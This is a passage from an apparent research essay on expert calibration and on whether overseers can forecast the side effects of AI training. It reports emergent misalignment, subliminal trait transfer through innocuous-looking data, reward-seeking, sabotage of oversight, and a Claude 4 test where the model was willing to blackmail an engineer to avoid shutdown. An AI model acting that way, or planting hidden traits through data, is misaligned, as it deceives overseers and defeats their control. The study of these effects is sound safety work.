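Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. A 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when meteorologists in Chicago forecast a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time. The agreement was similarly close for other probabilities. These forecasters answer the same question almost every day, state a number, and find out within a day or two whether it rained. They also know the local base rate and start from physical models of the atmosphere. As Kahneman and Klein would expect, meteorologists predict temperature and ordinary rain better than hail.

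*Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) cites a review by James Shanteau, who compared professions with good and bad calibration. Experts, however experienced, were well calibrated only where they regularly learned, in detail, how often they had been wrong.

### What overconfidence means

Psychologists use the word "overconfidence" for several different errors, which *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group* illustrates with a ten-question test. Overestimation is thinking one's performance or chances of success are better than they are, as when someone who got four questions right thinks they got six. Overplacement is wrongly believing that one did better than others, for example that one beat most of the class. Overprecision is being too certain that one's answers are correct, or giving too narrow a range.

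Forecasters can be overprecise without being overly optimistic. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has, since 1968, asked participants how likely it is that American economic measures such as growth or inflation will fall within particular ranges. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), researchers who examined 16,559 of these forecasts found that the participants were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were right in two-thirds of cases. Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) reports that the same researchers found little tendency among the forecasters to expect the economy to do better than it did.

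Their overprecision depends on how far ahead they forecast. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) divided the squared errors of forecasts from the same survey by the variance that the forecasters' own probabilities implied. For a well-calibrated group, this ratio would be one. Between one and two years ahead it was roughly two to four, so typical errors were about 1.4 to 2 times as large as the forecasters expected. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a range meant to contain the truth 90% of the time would contain it only about 76% to 59% of the time. For horizons of less than a year the ratio fell below one, so the forecasters were too cautious. The long-range estimates are imprecise, especially for inflation, and they depend on the method used to turn survey answers into a measure of uncertainty. Still, the pattern fits Kahneman and Klein's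 account, since people who forecast one quarter ahead learn the answer sooner.

Other experts' ranges are often worse. In *Managing Overconfidence* (1992), Russo and Schoemaker asked managers questions about their own industries and told them to give ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer. The ranges contained it 39% of the time for advertising managers and 50% for petroleum managers. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked chief financial officers for 80% ranges for stock-market returns, and only 36% of the ranges contained the actual return. Ordinary study participants do no better. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, their 90% ranges contained the correct answer about 30% to 35% of the time.

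Overprecision may harm oversight more than a mistaken best guess does. An overseer who expects a failure rate to stay near 5%, and is 90% sure it will not exceed 8%, may see no need for a safeguard against a rate of 20%.

### Predicting what an intervention will do

Political and economic forecasts are an imperfect comparison for an overseer's forecasts, because political and economic forecasters usually just watch events, while an overseer has to predict the effect of a deliberate change. Economists have studied this second kind of forecast by asking researchers to predict the results of experiments.

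In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 academic experts to predict the results of an experiment in which nearly 10,000 people recruited online pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes. Each person was in one of 18 conditions, which differed in essentially one paragraph of the instructions. Some conditions offered payment for each hundred points, and others offered a delayed payment, a donation to charity or a comparison with other people. DellaVigna and Pope gave the experts the results of three conditions with simple payments and asked them to predict the other fifteen.

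The experts' average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed by about 5% of the average score. Individual experts missed by 8%, and the average forecast beat 96% of them. Averaging only five experts improved accuracy a lot. Experts with higher academic rank, more citations or publications on a condition's topic were no more accurate, although the experts had expected frequently cited colleagues to be the most accurate. Undergraduates, business students and online workers predicted scores less accurately than the experts but ranked the conditions about as well.

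Knowing three of the results may explain much of the economists' accuracy. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) reanalysed this experiment by drawing straight lines between the three known scores and assuming that people respond only to the money they can expect. This simple rule predicted the results at least as well as the typical economist. Theories about human psychology led the economists to expect too much from small changes in the instructions. For example, they thought that delaying a payment by two weeks would lower the score of a little over 2,000 by 71 points, but it fell by 25. Similarly, Duan's best guide to a new training run was the result of an earlier one.

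Bowen also examined forecasts of large field trials. Most of these trials tested nudges, which are small changes in how somebody presents a choice or sends a reminder. The forecasters were practitioners, academics and staff of organisations that run such trials.

| Trials | Forecasters | Average forecast | Average result | Forecasters' squared error | Squared error of always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
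| 53 programmes to raise gym attendance | 90 | 2.5 extra visits a week | about 0.17 | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| 22 text-message reminders about flu vaccination | 24 | 4.5 extra people per 100 | 2.1 | 64.24 | 4.80 |
| 126 trials by two American nudge units | 237 | 4.98 percentage points | 1.61 | 54.59 | 7.48 |

In all three sets, the forecasters did worse than someone who always predicted no effect. They overestimated the effect of each of the 53 gym programmes. Milkman and colleagues, who ran the gym trial, found that outside judges could not even pick out the programmes that would work best. Experience helped only a little, if at all. Forecasters who had run more than five nudge trials still overestimated the effects by 2.2 percentage points.

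Averaging the forecasts would not have made them accurate. Mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the spread of the errors around that average, and a larger crowd can reduce only the spread. The gym forecasts were too high by 2.32 visits on average, so even a very large crowd's average would have had a squared error of at least 2.32², or about 5.4. For the other two sets of forecasts, the minimums are 5.8 and 11.4. All three are higher than the error of always predicting zero, although the gap for the flu messages is small. Averaging helped DellaVigna and Pope's experts because most of their errors were in different directions, whereas nearly all the gym forecasters erred in the same direction.

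Psychologists also overestimate how often published experiments in their field replicate. When 76 of them estimated the chance that each of 44 experiments would replicate, their average answer was 54%, while Bowen puts the true figure at about 32%. Their Brier score was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

Bowen accepts that forecasts may be noisy because people run experiments only when the answer is unclear, but this would not explain why the forecasts err in the same direction. He suggests that forecasters concentrate on the intervention and forget the weather, work schedules and moods that also affect whether someone goes to the gym. The outcomes are at least partly predictable. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, found that a language model working from the plans of economic trials had about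 half the squared error of always predicting zero.

Experts look somewhat better in the largest collection of such forecasts, which DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed in *Forecasting Social Science*. It contains 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters again overestimated the effects, but their average forecast predicted quite well which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, though expertise in the particular field did not help. More confident forecasters were less accurate. DellaVigna and Pope had found the opposite among students and online workers, so confidence is at best an unreliable guide to accuracy.

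### What product teams learn from experiments

Software companies have tested their own forecasts on a much larger scale. When a team wants to change a website, it can show the new version to a random share of visitors and the old one to the rest, then compare what the two groups do. The team designed the change, knows the code and normally has a measure it hopes to improve. By the time it runs the test, several people have judged the idea worth building.

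Most of these judgements turn out to be wrong. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), who ran experimentation programmes at large technology companies, report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they targeted. The share was about 10% to 20% for products that teams had already refined for years, such as the search engines Bing and Google.

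Teams also fail to recognise their best ideas. In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested a small change to how Bing displayed ad headlines. Managers gave it low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer saw that it would take little work and tried it. The change raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

An 80% failure rate does not prove that anyone was overconfident, because these figures don't include the probability of success that the teams assigned to each change. A team may sensibly test an idea with a 20% chance of success if the test is easy to run and the possible gain is large. The failure rate does show that a designer's approval gives an outsider little evidence that a change will work. Experience has not solved the problem, even though these teams get fast, clear results from thousands of tests. Further successes are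 harder to achieve because the teams have already made the improvements that were easy to foresee.

Product teams also watch guardrail metrics, such as loading speed and crashes, which a change is not supposed to affect. They do this because a change meant to improve one thing often damages another.

### Forecasts of AI progress and of AI's usefulness

AI researchers' forecasts have mainly been about how fast the field will advance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the 69-year gap must come largely from the wording. The survey's organisers warn that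 knowledge of AI does not imply skill at forecasting.

Most AI forecasts that can already be checked underestimated how fast progress would be. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on four AI tests. They expected the best model to solve 12.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022, but it solved 50.3%. Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answer was 2030 among AI experts and 2035 among forecasters with excellent general records. An AI reached that standard in July 2025, so the experts were closer but still about five years off.

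Earlier generations overestimated AI progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Recent forecasters have underestimated AI progress, while behavioural scientists overestimate the effects of their interventions. Because the direction of error varies, an overseer cannot take a standard correction from other fields, such as halving every predicted effect. Forecasters' ranges are too narrow more consistently than their predictions are too high or too low.

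Programmers have also misjudged how AI tools affect their own work. In early 2025 the research organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. The tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Afterwards, the programmers still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

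Later evidence has cast more doubt on the finding that AI slowed programmers down than on the finding that they could not tell whether it had helped. METR began a larger follow-up with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026 it estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for programmers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits, although both margins of error included no change. METR considered even these figures unreliable, and the true benefit probably larger, because many programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The original slowdown is therefore a poor guide to the effect of current tools. But the programmers in the first trial did not know whether AI had helped even when they had just finished the work. Each had done a given task only one way and never saw how long it would have taken the other way, just as Hogarth's hiring manager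 never sees how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

### Whether engineering is different

An engineer could object that most of this evidence concerns people, who are variable and hard to study. A model is a machine that its developers built, and they can copy it exactly and ask it the same question thousands of times. Engineers reliably predict whether a bridge will stand, so perhaps AI developers should resemble engineers more than political analysts. Kahneman and Klein offer some support for this by listing engineers, with weather forecasters, among the professionals who usually refuse to give judgements outside their competence. They connect this with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error.

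Structural engineers have a tested theory of how steel behaves, measurements of the steel they are using, and safety margins in case they are wrong. Not every engineering problem comes with these advantages. In the 1970s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set seven internationally known geotechnical engineers the harder problem of predicting how high an embankment on soft clay could rise before the ground gave way. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) reported that none of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, this would happen less than once in a hundred times. They had probably relied on similar assumptions, which would mean that their errors were not independent and that asking seven experts gave much less protection than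 it seemed to. The engineers understood the physics of clay very well, but they could not predict precisely how that particular ground would behave under a load it had not carried before.

The objection is right that AI developers have an advantage: they can retrain a copy of a model and measure the result, while Tetlock's experts could not rerun an election. But this improves a forecast only if somebody runs the experiment and records what happened. A developer who relies on understanding alone is more like the geotechnical engineers.

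Among these comparisons, the product experiments transfer best to training changes because they are already a form of engineering. The team knows exactly what it changed in the code, just as a developer knows what it changed in the data or rewards, but neither can be certain how a complicated system will respond. In both cases people choose a change because they expect it to help, measure the result against a version without the change, and may find that it has disrupted something else. The key-pressing and nudge experiments are a useful supplement because the forecasters gave numbers, so their errors can be measured.

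Even so, the percentages do not carry over. Product teams mostly try to improve something that is already well tuned, while fine-tuning often teaches a model a task it could not do before, so intended changes should succeed more often in fine-tuning than on a search page. "No effect" may also be a poor default forecast for fine-tuning, which can alter a model's behaviour with very little data. The parallel is stronger for side effects, because knowing what it meant to change does little to help a team predict what else will change.

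## Whether model training offers the cues and feedback that skill requires

Kahneman and Klein's conditions help us judge whether anyone could become good at predicting side effects, whatever their record so far. For training changes, the conditions require that the data or rewards contain usable cues, that those cues mean the same thing from one model to the next, and that overseers soon learn what each change did.

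### How data on one subject changes behaviour on another

A language model uses the same parameters to answer questions about Python and about marriage, so a training step that makes one answer more likely also changes the probability of others. The change is usually too small to matter, but it becomes serious when training strengthens something the model uses in many contexts, such as an attitude towards the user or a habit of disagreeing.

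Emergent misalignment is the best-known example. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer produced broad misalignment, but training on the correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

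Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because models trained on absurd advice gave more absurd answers, which Wang and colleagues counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. Even so, an overseer can't assume that data that looks only slightly wrong will do little harm.

A leading explanation is that the training changes which character the model plays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many people and fictional characters, because it has to predict what they would write next. Post-training then develops one of these characters, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that response to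 that prompt, and they expect the Assistant to become more like that character. Someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely than an ordinary programmer to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general.

This resembles updating on evidence:

new odds of a malicious character = old odds × (likelihood ratio)ⁿ

Here n is the number of examples, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a malicious character would be to write each one. Suppose the old odds are 1 to 1,000 and the ratio is 3. Ten examples multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so they become 59 to 1 in favour of the malicious character. This calculation shows how a series of mildly suspicious examples could add up to a large change, although training does not literally involve this calculation and real examples are not independent clues.

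The same account covers a stranger result, called weird generalisation. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it said that the United States had 38 states, which was last true in 1889. On Marks and colleagues' account, a person who uses those bird names probably lives in that period, so the training makes the Assistant into someone who lives then too.

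The account also explains why inoculation prompting works. In this remedy, the developer rewrites the training prompts so that the user explicitly asks for insecure code. Writing insecure code on request is no sign of malice, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1 and the broad misalignment does not appear. The original and rewritten datasets contain the same answers, so an overseer who read only the answers could not tell the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

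Several teams have looked for these characters inside models. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Among 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment and named the strongest the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four open models. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a persona pattern that was present in a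 model before any misaligned fine-tuning. This makes it more plausible that the pattern helps cause the misalignment, since a pattern found only afterwards might be a by-product.

Training data can also carry a trait without mentioning it. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait writes apparently unrelated material, and a "student" model trained on this material picks the trait up. Early experiments passed on a liking for particular animals through sequences of numbers. Ye and colleagues also tried a variant that uses ordinary text. It takes an existing dataset and scores each question-and-answer pair by how much an instruction to hold the trait would raise the teacher's probability of giving that answer:

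score = log p(answer | instruction, question) − log p(answer | question)

The method keeps only the highest-scoring pairs. Nobody wrote these answers to express the trait, and each fits it only slightly better than the pairs left out, but the small differences add up during training. Someone reading the pairs one by one might see no sign of the trait. But the variant is not very reliable. Ye and colleagues used it to make one dataset for each of eight behaviours, and only four passed their later checks. Subliminal methods worked best for simple preferences, such as siding with the invading aliens in a science-fiction novel.

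A more ordinary source of side effects is the way developers assemble post-training data. They combine many blocks, each meant to teach one thing, and the blocks differ in unintended ways. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is all public. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in this data, and 85% of these uses are in a single programming dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes responds to formally worded questions with unrequested code. About 250 examples teach the model to correct false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. When someone asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 wrongly denies that he did.

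Commercial models behave similarly. When Murray and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it answered no and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Haiku rejected the sum in all 20 attempts when asked "Is 2+5=7?" but in none of 20 when asked "Isn't 2+5=7?" Murray and colleagues tried dozens of rewordings and found no clear pattern in which ones triggered the error.

### Whether the effects follow learnable rules

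Murray and colleagues find their results reassuring, because a developer can in principle fix a failure that has an identifiable cause. When they trained models with fewer of the invention examples, or added examples that accepted true claims, the false denials became rarer. But they started from a known failure and worked backwards. Tülu 3's fine-tuning data contains about 940,000 examples and a vast number of coincidental patterns, and a forecaster would have to predict which of those patterns the model will pick up. The number of examples containing a pattern is a poor guide to its effect, since only 220 examples tell Tülu 3 who made it, yet they were enough for the model to claim at times that its developer had also made other companies' models.

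Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, propose a rule for predicting, before fine-tuning, which prompts will draw evil answers afterwards. They recorded the models' internal activity on the training prompts and 822 test prompts before fine-tuning, and used it to measure how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the test prompts closest to the training data drew the most evil answers. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73. Before fine-tuning it was only −0.07, so the pattern came from the training.

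This is good evidence of regularity, although Li and colleagues reported the correlation for the layer that gave the best result in each model. Many other layers showed the same pattern. The larger limitation is that the rule only predicts which prompts will draw bad answers from a model that is already misaligned. An overseer first needs to know whether the dataset will cause misalignment, and how much.

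Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They changed the format of training datasets but not the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into small computer programs, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. If the model were just inferring a character from the advice, the format should not matter so much. They also instructed models to play an evil character and found no relation between evilness and distance.

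Marks and colleagues could reply that a model might play a nastier character mainly in conversations that resemble its training. Both sides agree that side effects depend on what the model learned earlier, and the pre-existing persona features are hard to dismiss. Their disagreement matters because it affects how an overseer can make predictions. If the persona account is right, people can make useful predictions by reading the data and imagining who would write it, as they often do with other text. If distance inside the model matters more, the overseer needs an instrument to measure it, because reading the data won't reveal it.

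The persona account is also easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Marks and colleagues note that wrong medical answers could suggest a malicious Assistant or a sarcastic one. An overseer would have to predict which one the training will strengthen.

Other evidence suggests that the effects are fragile. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick recovery, but traces it largely to a difference in response length between the two training datasets, which few people checking a dataset for safety would think to compare. After the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, their models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

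Training results also vary by chance. Some of Schreiber and Goldstein's models behaved badly after one run but not after another, and some of the side effects Ye and colleagues found disappeared when they retrained. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. One version professed love for the universe, another became a Communist Party loyalist, and a third produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. This was a toy project in which the model scored its own answers, so small early differences could compound, and ordinary training should vary much less. A dataset's effect can also depend on the other data the developer mixes with it.

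Prediction is still possible, since a forecaster can give probabilities. A more serious obstacle is that a reader would not notice many of the cues that matter, including internal distances, answer lengths and the spread of a word across datasets.

### Whether lessons from older models carry over

Ye and colleagues provide the best evidence on stability. They used tests on Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, to build 6,575 datasets with side effects, then fine-tuned five other models on each dataset. They counted an effect as transferring to a model if the behaviour became significantly more common in that model after fine-tuning.

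| Datasets | Share that transferred to all five models |
|---|---|
| All | 72% |
| Those producing a nineteenth-century persona | 85% |
| Those producing unsafe answers about drunk driving | 55% |
| Those whose effect AI auditors predicted from the data | 84% |
| Those whose effect none of the AI auditors predicted | 53% |

These figures are fairly encouraging. Transfer to all five models is a strict test, so the chance that an effect will appear in any one new model is higher than the rate in the table. Some failures may also be due to chance, since a few effects would not have reappeared even in the original model. Murray and colleagues found similar stability in three versions of Tülu 3 that shared the same fine-tuning data. Although the largest had about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, all three learned the incidental patterns the researchers checked.

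However, the surprising effects carried over least from one model to another, possibly because they were weaker to begin with. The easiest way to produce a strong effect is to put more open demonstrations of the behaviour into the data, which also makes the effect easier to foresee. Whatever the reason, this limits how much overseers can learn from experience. They hardly need experience to foresee that flattering data will produce flattery. Experience should help most with effects that nobody would guess from reading the data, but lessons about those effects are the most likely to fail on the next model.

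The five models also had at most 14 billion parameters and came from only two families. More than 90% of the datasets transferred to the Llama models, which were close in size to the original, and 82% to the largest Qwen model, which was about eight times bigger. Size may matter more than family, though two figures are too few to settle it. If it does, lessons from small models may be less reliable for the largest commercial ones. Duan's results on intended changes also suggest that lessons from one model may not apply to another, since the gains from training one base model poorly predicted the gains from training another.

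An overseer's experience is most valuable when the new model resembles earlier ones in size, origin and training recipe. Developers change all of these between generations, sometimes at once.

### How soon and how clearly developers learn what happened

Developers can get an answer quickly by fine-tuning a small model and testing it, and they have begun to test large models during training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family for which Anthropic ran a live alignment assessment during training. The assessment revealed problems including a willingness, in fictional dilemmas, to take drastic actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 came out in May 2025, so even at a leading developer nobody has much more than a year or two of this kind of feedback, compared with more than a decade for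 Klein's fire commanders.

Ye and colleagues report that developers typically discover the side effects of datasets only after training, and often only after release. Internal measurements might help developers detect these effects earlier. In some of Wang and colleagues' runs, the toxic persona feature became more active before the model's answers showed any misalignment.

Even quick feedback can be hard to interpret. Developers commonly mix several reward functions with fine-tuning on example answers, as *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* describes. If sycophancy rises after an update that changed ten things, the overseer learns only that something in the update raised it. People in this position usually settle on the most plausible cause, and they may base their next forecast on a wrong explanation.

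Finding the real cause takes work. Murray and colleagues had a language model describe every prompt and answer in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data in short phrases. Given a bad answer, their program finds the 1,000 descriptions of training answers that most resemble what was wrong with it, then looks for what the corresponding prompts have in common. For the unwanted computer code, 831 of the 1,000 descriptions came from answers to formally worded prompts. This suggests a cause, but confirming it means training again without the suspected data. If a developer has combined 20 datasets, leaving out each one in turn would take 20 more training runs and leaving out every pair would take another 190, more than any developer will do for a large model.

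An overseer who correctly predicts what fine-tuning will do may still be wrong about the released model, because later stages of training can change its behaviour again. After Tülu 3 was fine-tuned, its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers and then used reinforcement learning. Murray and colleagues tracked three incidental patterns through these stages. Some grew stronger and others weaker, though they did not generally disappear, and the researchers found no simple scheme that would have predicted the changes.

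Overseers also get feedback only on what somebody measures. Wang and colleagues trained a model on real programming tasks where it had learned to cheat. Their usual test found no broad misalignment, but further tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. If they had run only the usual test, they would have concluded that the training was harmless.

Measuring more behaviours separately would give overseers better feedback. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tracks eight behaviours and compares each fine-tuned model with one trained on similar but harmless data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment misbehaved in quite different ways, and a low overall rate sometimes hid a large change in one behaviour. An overseer who sees only the overall rate could wrongly conclude that two datasets have the same effect.

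This resembles what Hogarth calls a wicked environment. If nobody measures a side effect, an overseer who failed to predict it will wrongly count the forecast as correct. If an overseer rejects a dataset as too risky, the developer usually never trains on it, so nobody finds out whether the warning was right.

### What is known about reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives an overseer less to read beforehand, but some of its results are easier to predict because it works rather like natural selection. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and training strengthens whatever the higher-scoring ones have in common. Whether training strengthens a behaviour should therefore depend heavily on how common it is at the start and how much better it scores than the alternatives.

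*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) turns this idea into an equation. If p is the share of responses that show a behaviour, its log-odds are L = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). If those responses score g standard deviations above the alternatives, then

change in L per batch of training = κη × g

where κη is a single constant for the whole training recipe. Suppose that κη is 0.05 and that g stays at 2, which is a simplification. L then rises by 0.1 per batch. A behaviour that starts in 1% of responses has an L of −4.6 and reaches half of all responses after 46 batches. One that starts in 0.01% of responses has an L of −9.2 and takes 92 batches. It is a hundred times rarer at the start but takes only twice as long. At batch 46, when the first behaviour has reached half of all responses, the second still appears in only about 1%. An overseer who tested a few hundred responses before the run would probably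 never have seen it.

Beam's developers fitted the constant to one run and used the method to predict how much each part of the reward would improve in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single pattern of change in models' parameters accounted for over 99% of their improvement in reasoning. The pattern grew so steadily that researchers could project the final result from early checkpoints. Both findings concern only improvements that the developers were deliberately rewarding.

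Behaviours that nobody rewards can also spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes in a population. Roughly,

change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with success + changes that selection does not explain

The researchers first trained an artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A hidden quality determined the reward. They gave the actions a trait that did not affect the reward but was correlated with this quality. Under the same reward function, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The researchers then tested the equation on small language models.

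Suppose a scoring program gives accurate answers higher scores, and a model's accurate answers happen to be its bluntest. Training will then tend to make the model blunter. An overseer could check for this before training by sampling answers from the existing model, scoring them, and seeing which traits correlate with high scores. These correlations are a much better cue than the scoring rules alone, but the overseer still has to think of measuring bluntness.

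The starting model also seems to matter. Wang and colleagues found that narrowly training OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and that the effect was stronger in a version without safety training. In their fine-tuning experiments on GPT-4o, earlier safety training made no meaningful difference. They suggest that the model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own responses, which fits the Beam equation. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found that good behaviour can spread too. When they rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations, the model improved well outside the training tasks.

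A model's eventual aims are harder to predict. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues took copies of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning. They used invented documents to teach each copy that its grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as its users, wanted something else, then observed which one it tried to please. Apollo Research, where several of the researchers work, concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking as training goes on. In December 2026 vigji, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. This was a small project for a training course and does not overturn the original result, but anyone who had generalised from that result to Olmo would have forecast wrongly. *Physics of RL* uses a toy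 model to argue that more varied training favours reward-seeking. If that is right, differences in how varied the training was could explain why some models develop it and others do not.

Specialists describe the field as immature. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They write that researchers still lack a principled understanding of how an agent's training history shapes its behaviour in new settings. In December 2026, Van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. They say that researchers discuss why traits become more or less common mostly through qualitative arguments, and propose a framework called Trait Selection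 Decomposition for measuring the training pressures instead. Such measurements could give forecasters better cues. Until they are widespread, experts will forecast unrewarded traits mostly from the kind of argument the framework is meant to test.

### Routine and novel changes

Whether training meets the conditions for skill depends on the change and on the behaviour being forecast. A change is routine if it repeats a familiar recipe on a similar model and the overseer is forecasting a behaviour that the developer already measures. It is novel if the data, the reward or the model is of a new kind, or if nobody has been tracking the behaviour.

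| Condition | Routine change | Novel change |
|---|---|---|
| Useful cues | Mostly met: earlier runs, the behaviour's starting rate and its link with reward all help | Partly met: cues probably exist, but many are invisible to a reader |
| Stability | Mostly met across similar models | Doubtful: only 53% of the least predictable effects appeared in all five models |
| Prompt, clear feedback | Partly met: tests are fast, but several changes at once obscure the cause | Mostly unmet: news may come only after release, or never |
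| Practice | Possible for people who record forecasts and check them | Very little, because few past cases are comparable |

An overseer could thus become skilled at routine forecasts, especially with the help of measurements and formulas, but would have little basis for intuition about novel ones. Kahneman and Klein would call this fractionated expertise.

The two kinds of change can also look alike. Ye and colleagues had an AI judge compare their datasets with real post-training data, and it rated many of them as just as natural. An overseer who had approved fifty ordinary-looking datasets without trouble would have good reason to feel confident about the next one, even if it was one of Ye and colleagues' datasets.

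## Tests of whether researchers can predict the effects of training

In November 2026, Ye and colleagues reported the most direct test of whether people can read training data and tell what it will do to a model. They showed some of their ordinary-looking datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which behaviour each would produce. The researchers did a little better than chance.

### What the researchers had to do

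Ye and colleagues made the datasets with automated searches for natural-looking training examples that changed a small model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They picked 64 datasets, eight for each of eight behaviours: encouraging self-harm, going along with drunk driving, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, acting distressed, talking like someone from the nineteenth century, favouring academia, and siding with the aliens in a science-fiction novel. Three language models had already tried to identify the behaviour behind each dataset. Ye and colleagues chose equal numbers of datasets that none, one, two or all three models had identified correctly, so the sample ranged from easy to hard.

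A dataset from the same collection consists of friendly answers to casual questions about leftover chicken, taco seasoning and how to explain carrying the one to a child. After training on it, the small model told someone who had drunk two glasses of wine with dinner that they could definitely drive home. None of the three language models had connected this data with drunk driving.

Each of the 25 researchers reviewed nine datasets in a session that Ye and colleagues expected to last about 50 minutes. For each dataset, they saw ten examples and could open all 150, search them and take notes. After at least 45 seconds, they chose one of the eight behaviours and rated their confidence on a six-point scale from "Guessing randomly" to "Highly confident". One of the nine datasets was an attention check that openly displayed the behaviour, and Ye and colleagues excluded the four people who got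 it wrong. The remaining 21, of whom 13 were PhD students, made 168 predictions about the other eight datasets.

In 63% of cases, the researchers named a behaviour that the dataset did produce, compared with 50% for random guessing. When only the behaviour that Ye and colleagues had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

### Why chance was 50%

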